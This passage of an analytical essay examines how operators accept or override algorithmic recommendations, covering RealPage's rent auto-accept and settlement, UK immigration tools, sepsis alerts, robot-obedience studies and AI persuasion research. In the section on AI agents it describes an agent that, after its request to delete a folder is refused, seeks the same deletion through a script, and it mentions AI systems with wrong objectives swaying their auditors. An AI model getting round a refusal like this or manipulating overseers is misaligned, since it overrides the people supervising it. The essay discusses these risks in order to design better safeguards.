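The plaintiffs alleged that RealPage trained its advisors to persuade landlords to widen the auto-accept limits. Under internal guidance, staff were to confirm during setup that auto-accept was on. Training material described building enough trust for clients to let it run with very wide limits, "AKA—accept all recommendations". If a landlord did not want auto-accept, advisors were supposed to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%, at which it would never accept a change, and after that they only had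 to argue about the size of the limits.

With a variant called partial auto-accept, a limit can provide less oversight than it appears to. If a landlord sets a daily limit of 4% and the software recommends an increase of 5%, the rent goes up by 4% immediately, though the landlord might expect the software to refer the whole increase to a person. Most of the increase therefore takes effect before anyone reviews it, even though large changes most need review.

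### What the acceptance figures show

RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final price was within 1% of it. By that definition, the average acceptance rate for new leases was 40 to 50% between January 2017 and June 2023, according to the Department of Justice and the states. That is far from rubber-stamping and looks like good evidence for RealPage's side. Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, reported that RealPage itself put the rate for new leases below 50%.

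The plaintiffs replied that the definition was too narrow. Nearly 60% of final prices were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and more than 85% were within 5%. A manager who gets a recommendation of $2,000 and chooses $1,940 has rejected it by RealPage's count, but she may have started from $2,000 and lowered it slightly. One RealPage employee thought the gap between the recommended and final prices was a better measure of the software's influence than the share of acceptances.

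However, if most daily changes are small, even a manager who ignores the software completely will usually set prices that fall within the wider bands. Suppose yesterday's rent was $2,000, the software recommends $2,040 and the manager keeps the rent at $2,000. She has refused the whole increase, but her price is still within 2.5% of the recommendation. The 85% figure therefore doesn't show that the software influenced 85% of prices. Measuring its influence would require knowing what managers would have charged without the recommendation.

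In its *Revenue Management FAQs* (2022), RealPage gave a much higher figure, calling it "common and expected" for landlords to follow about 80 to 95% of recommendations. Part of the gap between this and the later figure of under 50% could come from different definitions of following a recommendation. The same software can have an override rate of more than half or less than a fifth, depending on how close the landlord's price must be to the recommended one to count as accepted.

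According to the plaintiffs, even rejecting every recommendation had only a limited effect. The manager's decision set the price of a floor plan, but the software then calculated a price for each apartment, start date and lease length. It could raise the price of leases that would end when many other apartments were due to become available. For landlords that used a "market seasonality" setting, this step drew on competitors' confidential data, so the manager would still have charged rents that depended partly on that data.

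### The settlement

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025 without going to trial or admitting the allegations. In the company's announcement, its lawyer Stephen Weissman said, "[W]e deny any wrongdoing."

The Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) forbids RealPage to offer software that "prohibits, disincentivizes, or impedes in any way" a user's ability to reject or override a price. Software that lets users accept prices in bulk but not reject them in bulk would be hard to reconcile with that wording. RealPage also may not give landlords incentives to accept prices, or give its own staff incentives to get landlords to accept them.

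Auto-accept remains legal, but each user has to set the limits individually, so a landlord can no longer end up with limits of 3% a day and 8% a week without choosing them. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), an outside monitor will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of up to 18 months. The judgment runs for seven years, though the government can end it after four.

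These terms remove obstacles that RealPage puts in the way of overrides, but a landlord may create similar ones. The judgment expressly lets landlords record in the software why staff rejected a price, so they seem free to require a written reason for rejecting a price but not for accepting one. Such records can be useful, but a property manager whose employer keeps the old form would notice little difference. Her employer may also set the auto-accept limits as wide as it likes.

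Relying on overrides has a deeper problem here, because the model above assumes that the operator feels some of the harm that matters. A tenant who pays too much rent is harmed, but the landlord gains and the property manager may lose nothing. Removing obstacles to refusal helps the manager act on her own judgement, but she may judge that a higher rent is good for business.

The American Antitrust Institute, a non-profit group that promotes competition, raised a related objection during the public comment period. Its *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026) gives the example of software that recommends a 20% rent increase to every landlord in an area. Each landlord, expecting competitors to have received similar advice, could safely raise rents by 10%. By RealPage's definition, all of them would have rejected the recommendation, but rents would still have gone up. The institute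 asked the government how the settlement would prevent this.

A federal judge in North Carolina has since approved the settlement, Dixon (2026) reported on 19 May 2026 in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. In a filing that July, the Department of Justice (2026) referred to the judgment as entered. The settlement resolves only the federal government's claims against RealPage. A group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the deal had made their own claims pointless, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

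Renters had sued separately. Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court in Tennessee had approved settlements worth nearly $360 million. Neither outcome shows that the plaintiffs described the override procedure accurately.

### The Home Office's IPIC tool

A smaller asymmetry exists in Britain, where the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend cases and actions to its staff. The campaign group Privacy International obtained some internal documents about the tool after a year of freedom-of-information requests. It reports in *Automating the hostile environment* that officials have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one. The group fears that officials with heavy backlogs will approve recommendations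 because that is less work.

The Home Office's reply appears in *Decision notice* (2024), a ruling by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection and freedom-of-information law. The ministry said it encourages staff to reject a recommendation if the action is not appropriate, and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It described IPIC as a set of rules for ordering work that uses no trained model. It also said IPIC does not recommend whether to grant an application or release someone on bail.

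Accepting a recommendation also does not set the action in motion, because a member of staff still has to enter it in the main casework system. If nobody does, nothing happens to the migrant, which weakens the comparison with RealPage's auto-accept. The extra step also complicates the claim that accepting is less work. An official who rejects a recommendation has to write an explanation, but one who accepts may have to make the entry, and it is unclear which takes longer. If someone else makes the entry, accepting is still easier for the official who sees the recommendation first.

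Privacy International's other complaint is that officials can change a rejection for longer than they can change an acceptance. The group sees this as a further push towards accepting, but under the cost model it encourages rejecting. An official who knows she can undo a mistaken rejection has less to fear from rejecting. If this halves L0 to 50 while L1 stays at 100, the threshold for a free override falls from 0.5 to about 0.33. Officials also have reason to be careful about accepting, because an acceptance binds them sooner.

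The rule can also do harm by giving officials less time to reverse an acceptance than a rejection. An official might accept a recommendation and then discover that the record has the wrong person's photograph. Privacy International notes that Home Office records have had wrong names, photographs or immigration status in thousands of cases. The longer period for changing rejections could also give a supervisor more time to press an official to accept the recommendation. For decisions that can lead to enforcement, it would be safer to let officials reverse acceptances for at least as long as rejections.

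The Commissioner accepted the Home Office's description of the tool and allowed the ministry to withhold the remaining information. But the case concerned whether the ministry could keep parts of its documents secret, and the Commissioner did not examine how carefully officials review recommendations in practice. Even without a target for accepting recommendations, a ministry can have a long queue of cases, which gives staff a reason to avoid writing explanations.

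In a separate complaint on 18 August 2025, Privacy International asked the same regulator to investigate IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review the electronic monitoring of migrants. The group's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* objects to "design nudges" that encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. It argues that some decisions may involve so little human input that they are in effect fully automated, which data protection law restricts. At the end of May 2026, the group's page on the complaint listed no outcome.

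### When silence counts as approval

A veto window, level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, is less drastic than auto-accept because the operator can still object before the system acts. But only refusing takes effort. With p = 0.05 and s = 0.1, noticing, opening and checking a message is still worth at most 0.5 to the operator.

Some errors will take effect because the operator did not reach them before the deadline. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. The operator opens 60% of them in time and recognises 80% of the wrong ones he opens. He stops 24 errors and 26 take effect. He never saw 20 of those 26, so a larger override button or the removal of a form would not have stopped them. If every action waited for his review and he worked to the same standard, he would stop 40 errors, but the 950 correct recommendations would also have to wait.

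Whether it is worth waiting for the operator depends on how much harm a delay does. Let p be the chance that a recommendation is wrong, L1 the harm from acting on a wrong one, and D the harm from delaying a correct one. Acting without the operator does an expected harm of p·L1, and waiting for him does (1 − p)·D if he catches every error. With p = 0.05 and L1 = 100, acting by default is better only if D is above about 5.3. If he would catch only 80% of the errors, waiting prevents less harm, so the threshold falls to about 4.2.

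Delaying sepsis treatment can easily cause serious harm, so there is a case for letting some first steps go ahead unless somebody objects. But if nobody reviews a recommended rent increase, the rent stays the same for another day and the landlord may lose a few dollars on a new lease. Urgency is therefore not a convincing reason for auto-accept in rent setting, though it does save landlords a good deal of work across thousands of apartments.

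Whether a veto window is long enough depends on how many decisions share it. An hour is generous for one recommendation, but if forty arrive together, it leaves 90 seconds for each, even if the operator does nothing else. Filling in a form to object takes up some of that time, so a tight deadline makes paperwork more of a deterrent.

One remedy is to start the clock when the operator opens the message, so that he cannot lose his veto because he was in a meeting. But a recommendation in a message he never opens will never take effect, so in practice this is prior approval, with its delays. Another remedy is to pass unanswered messages to a second person, as the wearable-sensor system did when it alerted the senior nurse after thirty minutes. This protects against one person's absence, but it takes the time of someone who may be just as busy.

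A deployer can also let people undo an action after the deadline. This helps most if the action does little harm in the meantime. If a rent takes effect by mistake, the landlord can correct it the next morning, but by then a tenant may have signed a year's lease at the higher price.

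## What happens when a system asks again after a refusal

A re-prompt is a request to reconsider a recommendation that the operator has already rejected. Suppose a physician dismisses a sepsis alert at 14:00 and the nurse goes back to treating the woman's asthma. When the physician opens her chart at 14:20, the same alert is on the screen. The repeated alert could lead him to correct a mistake or to abandon a correct decision.

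The wearable-sensor system sent reminders only about alerts that nobody had acknowledged, which is different from asking again after a refusal.

### New evidence and repetition

Whether it is reasonable for a system to ask again depends mostly on what has changed since the refusal. Suppose the nurse has talked to the ambulance crew and puts the chance of sepsis at 30%. If the software repeats the same alert because of the same readings, he has no reason to change his estimate. But if a new blood test gives a result four times as likely in a patient with sepsis as in one without, the odds rise from 3:7 to 12:7, and he should put the chance at about 63%.

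Software that recalculates a risk score every hour, as COMPOSER does, can hide this difference. The woman might score 0.80 at 14:00 and again at 15:00 because the record still holds the same lactate result and the salbutamol has not worn off. The second score looks like new evidence but adds very little to the first. The recurring lactate prompt that TREWS replaced was a clearer example of repetition without new evidence.

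One argument for repeating a recommendation when nothing has changed is that the nurse may have dismissed the first alert by reflex while talking to someone else, and a second would make him look properly. But the software usually cannot distinguish a reflex from a considered refusal, so it would also repeat the alert to a nurse who had thought about it.

### What repetition does to right and wrong refusals

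Suppose each repeated request has a 10% chance of changing the operator's mind, whether or not the refusal was right. The operator would then still be refusing after five repeats 59% of the time (0.9⁵) and after ten repeats 35% of the time. The 10% figure is made up for illustration.

Suppose operators have refused 100 recommendations, 60 rightly and 40 wrongly. After five repeats, about 25 of the right refusals have become mistaken acceptances, and about 16 of the wrong refusals have become correct acceptances. The repeats have caused about eight more errors than they corrected. If both kinds of error do equal harm, this sort of repetition helps only when more than half of the original refusals were wrong.

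A re-prompt with relevant new evidence can do much better because it affects wrong and right refusals differently. If it changes the operator's mind in half of the 40 wrong refusals and a tenth of the 60 right ones, it corrects 20 errors and causes six.

A steady 10% is probably unrealistic. Operators may stop reading a message they have seen before, or resist it because they resent the pressure. Those who are easily persuaded also give way early, so the ones who remain are harder to move. The table shows how much this matters. In all three cases, the first repeat changes 10% of refusals.

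| Effect of each repeat | Refusals left after 5 repeats | Refusals left after 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Always a 10% chance of changing the operator's mind | 59% | 35% |
| A 10% chance at first, halving with each repeat | 82% | 81% |
| No effect on half of operators, a 20% chance for the other half | 66% | 55% |

In the second case, the later repeats change almost nobody's mind but still take up operators' time. They may also lead operators to dismiss the message without reading it, which becomes dangerous when a later one contains new evidence.

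### Repeated alerts in hospitals

Most of the evidence on repeats comes from rule-based alerts, which fire when a record meets a fixed condition. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. They had received almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers counted an alert as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it for the same patient in the same year. For a typical clinician, about a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug warnings were repeats.

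Clinicians who received more repeated reminders accepted fewer reminders. The acceptance rate was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats, and 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit. The number of patients a clinician saw made no significant difference, so a heavy workload alone does not seem to explain the pattern.

Ancker and colleagues also found that clinicians who had overridden a reminder once overrode later repeats 87.9% of the time. For drug warnings, the figure was 99.9%. Repeating a reminder after a refusal therefore succeeded about 12% of the time, and repeating a drug warning about 0.1% of the time. If those rates stayed constant with each repeat, only about 52% of refused reminders would still be refused after five repeats, which is close to the illustration above, compared with more than 99% of refused drug warnings.

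Even the 12% does not show that repetition wore anyone down. A clinician might postpone a vaccination because the patient has a fever and give it at the next visit, and the records would show a refusal followed by an acceptance. The researchers also did not check which overrides were correct, so the lower acceptance among clinicians who saw many repeats could be harmful or sensible.

The study also tested two explanations of alert fatigue, the tendency to respond less to alerts after receiving many of them. One is overload, in which clinicians cannot pick out the useful alerts among the useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect as it becomes familiar. The results fitted overload better. Acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination, and late in the season many patients had probably had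 the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

If overload is the main cause, changing an alert's colour or wording will help less than removing repeats.

Studies of other hospital systems have found similar problems. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies that looked at alerts from wearable sensors, of which 30 found mainly negative effects and 14 mainly positive ones. Some staff ignored alarms or switched them off. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart to do something else. For one, updating the patient's resuscitation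 status was not a priority at that moment. A repeated prompt that appears every time a clinician opens the chart has the same timing problem, even if its content is correct.

This evidence is about the number, timing and relevance of alerts in general. The Epic model does use machine learning, but its low acknowledgement figure does not separate first alerts from repeats after a refusal.

### Hard stops

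A hard stop is an alert that blocks the operator from continuing until its condition is met. It is more forceful than a re-prompt, which still lets the operator repeat the refusal and continue.

Strom and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that came close to a hard stop. It was meant to keep clinicians from ordering warfarin, a blood thinner, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding. According to *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, the alert caused clinically important delays for four patients who needed treatment immediately. The trial ended early because of the delays.

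The combination is usually a bad idea, so the alert was probably right far more often than it was wrong, but a hard stop may still have done more harm than good. Suppose a hard stop blocks 100 orders, of which 95 are mistakes and five are urgent and correct. If each mistake would have done two units of harm and delaying each urgent order does 50, the hard stop prevents 190 units of harm and causes 250. An alert that the physician could override would have let the five urgent orders through, along with some of the mistakes.

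Almost all the studies in the review reported that alerts improved prescribing, so the case against hard stops doesn't apply to alerts in general. But patients can end up worse off even when an alert changes prescribing as intended. The review mentions that surgical infections rose after the introduction of an alert designed to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

### When a machine urges people to continue

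Psychologists have studied more directly what happens when someone wants to stop and a machine tells them to carry on. They modeled their studies on Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which an experimenter pressed volunteers to give what they believed were electric shocks to another person. When a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter answered with a fixed series of increasingly insistent instructions, called prods.

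Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, used a tedious task instead of electric shocks. Two of the researchers describe the experiment in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). Participants changed the extensions of computer files by hand for up to 80 minutes, after being told three times that they could leave whenever they liked. Half worked under a man in a lab coat and half under a 58 cm robot with a childlike voice. When participants tried to quit, they were prodded to continue. The first prod was "Please Continue. We need more data" and the fourth was "The experiment requires that you continue." Anyone who still insisted on leaving could go. If a participant gave in and tried to quit again later, the prods started again from the first.

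Of the participants, 86% carried on to the end with the human experimenter and 46% with the robot. Many argued with the robot or offered it compromises. Some said afterwards that they had thought it might be broken but had kept going anyway.

*Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reports a later series of experiments in which about half of the participants also continued under a robot's direction after saying that they wanted to stop. The robot's physical form had no detectable effect, and the researchers suggested that its apparent authority mattered more.

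The study in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) is closer to the situation of an operator who has evidence to support their decision. In it, 60 civilians and 91 US Air Force Academy cadets practised finding hostile vehicles in radar images until they felt ready for a test. At intervals, they saw a made-up score just above the pass mark. Whenever a participant asked to move on, a human or robot coach told them to keep practising, up to four times, however well they had done. In the third prompt, the coach acknowledged that their performance was "adequate".

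Civilians practised for another 22 minutes on average with the human coach and about ten minutes with a robot. For cadets, it was about 28 minutes with the human and between eight and eleven with the various robots. Most participants carried on for a while even though they had every sign that they were ready and the coach gave them no evidence that they weren't. In a hospital, ten minutes is a lot of somebody's time to spend on a message that contains no information.

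Newer results from Poland are similar. Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) repeated the file-renaming task and found that 63% of participants obeyed a robot and 75% a human. SWPS University, where the researchers work, reports that a pause of more than ten seconds triggered verbal encouragement, and that participants took 82 seconds per file under the robot but 23 under the human. Counting only who finished can therefore overstate how fully people complied. In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used a version of the electric-shock task and found very high obedience under both a professor and a robot. With only 20 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

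Psychologists disagree about why people in such experiments continue. As PsyPost explains, Milgram thought that people under authority enter an "agentic state" and lose awareness of the consequences of their actions. Supporters of a newer account, engaged followership, argue that participants continued because they identified with the scientific project.

If Milgram was right, the danger with an advisory system is a message that sounds like an order from the hospital. If the newer account is right, a message that appeals to something the nurse already cares about, such as "Early treatment saves lives", could be more effective than an order, even though it contains no information about his patient. The robot experiments cannot show which account is right, because their prods mixed appeals to the project ("We need more data") with statements that the participant had to continue.

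They also differ from overrides. A person who renames another hundred files spends more time on the task without changing her mind about a fact, whereas a nurse who accepts a sepsis alert on the third request acts on a diagnosis he had rejected. He might hold out longer because a patient could be harmed, or give in sooner because he is less sure he is right.

### Advisers that argue back

A conversational adviser can respond to a refusal with arguments. If the nurse types that salbutamol explains the lactate result, a language model can reply with six reasons why it might not, and it can continue for as long as he keeps answering.

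Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested how persuasive conversations with AI models can be. In their first experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation in which an AI model or a human tried to persuade them. Some of the human persuaders were debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The AI models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than these debaters did. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

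The AI models' advantage seems to have come from the amount of material they produced. They wrote 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

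An operator who has refused a recommendation could therefore face a long, fast and partly wrong reply that he has no time to check. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the related danger that an AI system with the wrong objectives could sway the people who audit it. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is only mildly reassuring, because an order for antibiotics takes effect within minutes, long before the nurse might change his mind again.

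The effects would probably be smaller at work. The participants had agreed to a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, while the nurse has a patient to examine and can't spare that long. The researchers had also instructed the models to persuade, and many people hold political opinions on subjects they know little about. Arguments can also help the nurse if he is wrong, since a model might point out a fever he had overlooked. But that takes one sentence, and the experiment gives no reason to think the other 280 words would make his decision more accurate.

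### Several advisers that agree

A system can show the operator that other models agree with it instead of repeating itself. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend. They gave an answer, read advice from one, three or five AI models, and then gave a final answer. Every model was right exactly 70% of the time.

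The table shows how often participants with three advisers kept their own correct answer when most of the models were wrong.

| Prediction | All three models agreed | One model dissented |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% |

A single dissenting model made participants much more likely to stand by a correct answer. Those who had started with a wrong answer, however, were more likely to switch when all three models were right. In two of the three tasks, participants made more accurate decisions with three models than with one. Using five brought no further gain. The advice appeared one model at a time, and one participant said that "Repeated similar opinions felt pressuring."

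Agreement among models deserves more weight when they make their mistakes independently. If three independent models are each right 70% of the time, they are all right in 34.3% of cases and all wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If they are three copies of one model, they always agree, and the answer is right only 70% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba drew their models from a single collection trained on the same 500 cases, so the figure for their panels probably lay in between. Products an operator might consult can also share training data, so a re-prompt that reads "Three models now recommend treatment" may give him much less new evidence than he would assume.

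No study appears to have isolated what happens when a current AI adviser repeats a recommendation that a professional has refused. The robots pressed people to continue a task, the chatbots argued about politics, and the panels gave their advice before participants had rejected any of it. A hospital could test this directly without much difficulty by randomly assigning refused recommendations to no repeat, a plain repeat, or a repeat with one new fact, then counting how many correct and incorrect refusals clinicians reversed in each group.

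### Agents that ask for approval all day

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in many steps, such as editing files, running programs or sending messages. Some agents ask for permission before each step that could do damage, so one person may get dozens of requests in a day. Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve such requests with less and less scrutiny.

Suppose a programmer's agent makes 120 requests a day and a proper check of each takes 30 seconds. Checking them all would take an hour. If one request in 500 would cause damage, she would meet a harmful one about every four days, so on most days the hour of checking would find nothing. The earlier argument about effortless overrides applies more strongly here, because she has to make the effort of checking 120 times a day.

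Fatigue leads clinicians and programmers to make different mistakes. A tired clinician misses good advice because dismissing a hospital reminder is usually the quickest way to get past it, while a tired programmer lets bad actions through because approving an agent's request is the quickest way to get it working again. Evidence that clinicians override most of their alerts therefore doesn't show that a company can rely on its staff to stop an agent.

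An agent may also respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do the same thing. It might ask to delete a folder, be refused, and then ask to run a script that deletes the folder as one of its steps. This looks like a new request on the screen, but it is effectively a re-prompt. One approval is enough to delete the folder, so if the programmer mistakenly approves 1% of such requests, 50 attempts give the agent a 39% chance of deleting it.

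The deployer can cut the number of requests by allowing harmless actions in advance, such as reading files within the project, and reserving approval for actions that are hard to reverse. Reviewing each request more carefully is unlikely to solve the problem of repeated requests. If the agent has an "always allow" button, it also needs a "never allow" button. Without one, a refusal lasts only until the next request, even though an approval can last for the whole project.

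### Article 25 of the Digital Services Act

European law already recognises repeated requests as a possible form of manipulation. Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms to design interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It lets the European Commission issue guidelines on how this rule applies to particular practices, including repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, especially through pop-ups that interfere with their use of the service.

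The article lists repeated requests, but bans them only when they also meet the general test of deceiving, manipulating or impairing. It does not apply to practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

More importantly for operators, the article applies only to online platforms, which are services such as social networks and marketplaces that store information from users and spread it to the public. Sepsis software that a hospital buys for its nurses and rent-setting tools for landlords are not online platforms. A shopper on a marketplace may therefore be protected from a pop-up that a nurse would have to tolerate, although the nurse's choice can matter far more. A hospital could still use the article's wording in its contract with the provider.

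### Rules for asking again

A system is justified in asking once more if relevant evidence has arrived since the refusal. Clinicians should decide in advance what counts as relevant, such as a new fever or a set rise in lactate. Otherwise, small changes in a score, such as from 0.80 to 0.81, could trigger another alert every hour. When a mistaken refusal could cause death or permanent harm, there is also a case for asking the operator to confirm it immediately, once, while showing a fact they may have missed. After the operator confirms, the system should not ask again until new relevant evidence arrives.

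The message should begin with what has changed since the refusal and respond to the reason the operator gave. For the nurse, it could read "Lactate has risen from 3.1 to 4.6 since 14:00, with no salbutamol since 13:30." He can check both facts, and together they weaken his explanation. "High risk of sepsis: please reconsider" gives him nothing to check. If the adviser is conversational, it should give its new evidence in a sentence or two and add more only if he asks. If it mentions that other models agree, it should state whether they used the same data.

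A refusal should stay in force for the whole decision, not just for one screen. When the nurse's shift ends, the next nurse should see the refusal and the reason for it, so that the alert does not reappear to someone who has not heard about the salbutamol. Sending a rejected recommendation to other people until one accepts it, as in the escalation to a supervisor at RealPage, is also a form of re-prompting. If a second opinion is necessary, the second person should know that the first refused and why. When an operator rejects a result that an agent proposes, the refusal should cover any command that would produce that result.

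A refusal should not last forever, because patients change. A physician who dismisses a sepsis alert could set it to return with the next blood test or after four hours, whichever comes first. This would work much like the pause button in TREWS. When the alert returns, refusing it should take no more effort than it did the first time, and if nobody responds, the earlier refusal should stand.

The same rules should apply when a person accepts a recommendation. If the nurse had started antibiotics and later results pointed away from sepsis, he would need to hear about them as much as about a rising lactate after a refusal. A system that reopens only refusals will move decisions towards its own advice, even if every message it sends is accurate.

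## Managers, targets and legal blame

Nurses may be afraid to refuse alerts even if the hospital stops its software from repeating refused ones. They may need a superior to approve each refusal, their managers may measure how closely they follow the software, or they may expect a disciplinary meeting if they go against its advice and turn out to be wrong. A hospital won't find these problems by testing the software before buying it, because they don't appear on the screen.

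### Asking permission to refuse

In the invented sepsis case, the nurse could start treatment alone but needed a physician to dismiss the alert. Some real nurses describe the same arrangement. In *When AI Overrules the Nurses Caring for You*, a 2023 Wall Street Journal article, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California described a sepsis alert that she was sure was wrong, because her patient had leukaemia, which can itself produce abnormal blood counts. She said she needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could face discipline if she was mistaken, so she followed the protocol and drew the patient's blood.

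Senator Ed Markey has given a similar account, based on what health workers told him. MeriTalk reports that he told a Senate hearing that some nurses cannot override clinical software "without the permission of a supervisor who is three floors away", and that employers had sanctioned health workers for disagreeing with an algorithm. The remarks MeriTalk quotes don't identify a hospital.

A hospital can have a good reason for such a rule, because a tired nurse may dismiss a correct alert and a physician may notice something the nurse has missed. But the hospital could get the same second opinion with an "I doubt this" button that sends the alert and the nurse's reason to the physician while the nurse stays with his patients.

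By 2026 the dispute in California had reached the state legislature. Assemblymember Liz Ortega said that managers expected nurses to follow the software's output, according to Capitol Weekly's *AB 2575*. She called this a "double bind" because nurses risked blame if they followed a wrong recommendation and retaliation if they overrode it. National Nurses United, the union that backed her bill against such retaliation, announced in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills* that the legislature had passed it.

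The California Hospital Association objected that a clinician who overrode the software and harmed a patient would be "insulated from remedial actions". Ortega replied that nurses would still have to follow the standard of care, which is what a competent professional would do. Hospital groups also opposed a bill to give a doctor or nurse the final say over care, arguing that its definition of AI could cover widely used tools that are already regulated. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* reports that members of the nurses' union picketed Kaiser hospitals over AI in the week after that bill passed.

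The hospitals' worry about accountability is reasonable, since a nurse can override an alert carelessly. Neither the union's announcement nor the association's objection includes figures on how often hospitals punish nurses for overrides, so the size of the problem is unclear. Even rare punishment can affect decisions, because a nurse who has heard of one colleague's disciplinary meeting may hesitate to override an alert.

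### The 1% target at naviHealth

Managers can also set targets that influence decisions they never review individually. naviHealth, a UnitedHealth Group company, manages care after hospital stays for private Medicare plans, which insure mostly older Americans. Its software, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate how long the patient will need care, for example in a nursing home.

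In 2023 the health news site STAT published an investigation of naviHealth. Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, which summarises the series, reports an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. It also reports that the company pressured employees to follow the predictions almost exactly or face dismissal.

For a single patient, a 1% margin leaves very little room for judgement. If the software predicts a stay of 17 days, 1% is about four hours. But the target applied overall, so a longer stay for one patient could offset a shorter stay for another. Across many thousands of patients, a well-calibrated model's predictions might come within 1% of the total even if staff ignored them.

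Chance matters much more for a single employee. In an invented example, a care coordinator has 20 patients with predicted stays of 17 days each, or 340 days in total, and the stays they need differ from the predictions with a standard deviation of six days. Her total would vary by about 27 days through chance, while a 1% target would allow her 3.4. Even if she judged every case perfectly, she would hit the target only about one time in ten. To hit it more often, she would have to move patients' stays towards the predictions, or make up for one patient's extra week by shortening other stays. The summary doesn't explain how naviHealth applied the target to individuals.

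naviHealth denied that the software decides coverage. In a statement to Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, it said the tool "is not used to make coverage determinations" and serves as a guide to what help a patient may need. UnitedHealth repeated the denial to Healthcare Dive when patients' families sued in November 2023, and said the lawsuit had no merit.

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes the company's procedure in more detail. Care coordinators, licensed professionals such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve coverage but not deny it. If a coordinator cannot determine that care is medically necessary, a physician reviews the case and decides. The company had about 2,000 coordinators and 122 physicians who did these reviews.

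If this description is accurate, the formal procedure makes it easier to exceed the prediction than to enforce it. A coordinator can approve more days alone, but she has to involve a physician before anyone can stop coverage. A target backed by discipline could reverse this, because she would have the authority to approve another week but a strong personal reason not to use it. Whether staff at naviHealth could freely override the prediction therefore depends on how managers evaluated, paid and disciplined them, not only on their formal authority.

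### The Lokken lawsuit

The families' lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, may eventually answer that question. According to The Hospitalist, the complaint alleges that employees had to follow the predictions strictly and that the company disciplined those who did not. A federal judge allowed the breach-of-contract claims to proceed because the insurer had promised in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

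UnitedHealth initially produced evaluation and pay documents only for medical directors involved in nursing-home claims. The plaintiffs argued that this left out the staff who deal with patients. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), a magistrate judge mostly agreed. She ordered the company to produce documents on evaluation, pay and discipline for all post-acute care coordinators, including medical directors who make recommendations, going back to November 2017. She refused a wider request for every naviHealth employee's disciplinary records and postponed the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage.

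The order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This fits the families' account, but the insurer brought in the new company and the new software together, so the increase does not show which one caused it.

The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed these denials, and that about 90% of the appealed denials were reversed. The 90% is not the software's error rate, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate may have more effect on how staff behave. At two appeals per 1,000 denials, a staff member who starts a wrongful denial will rarely see it challenged, while every stay that runs past the prediction appears in their figures.

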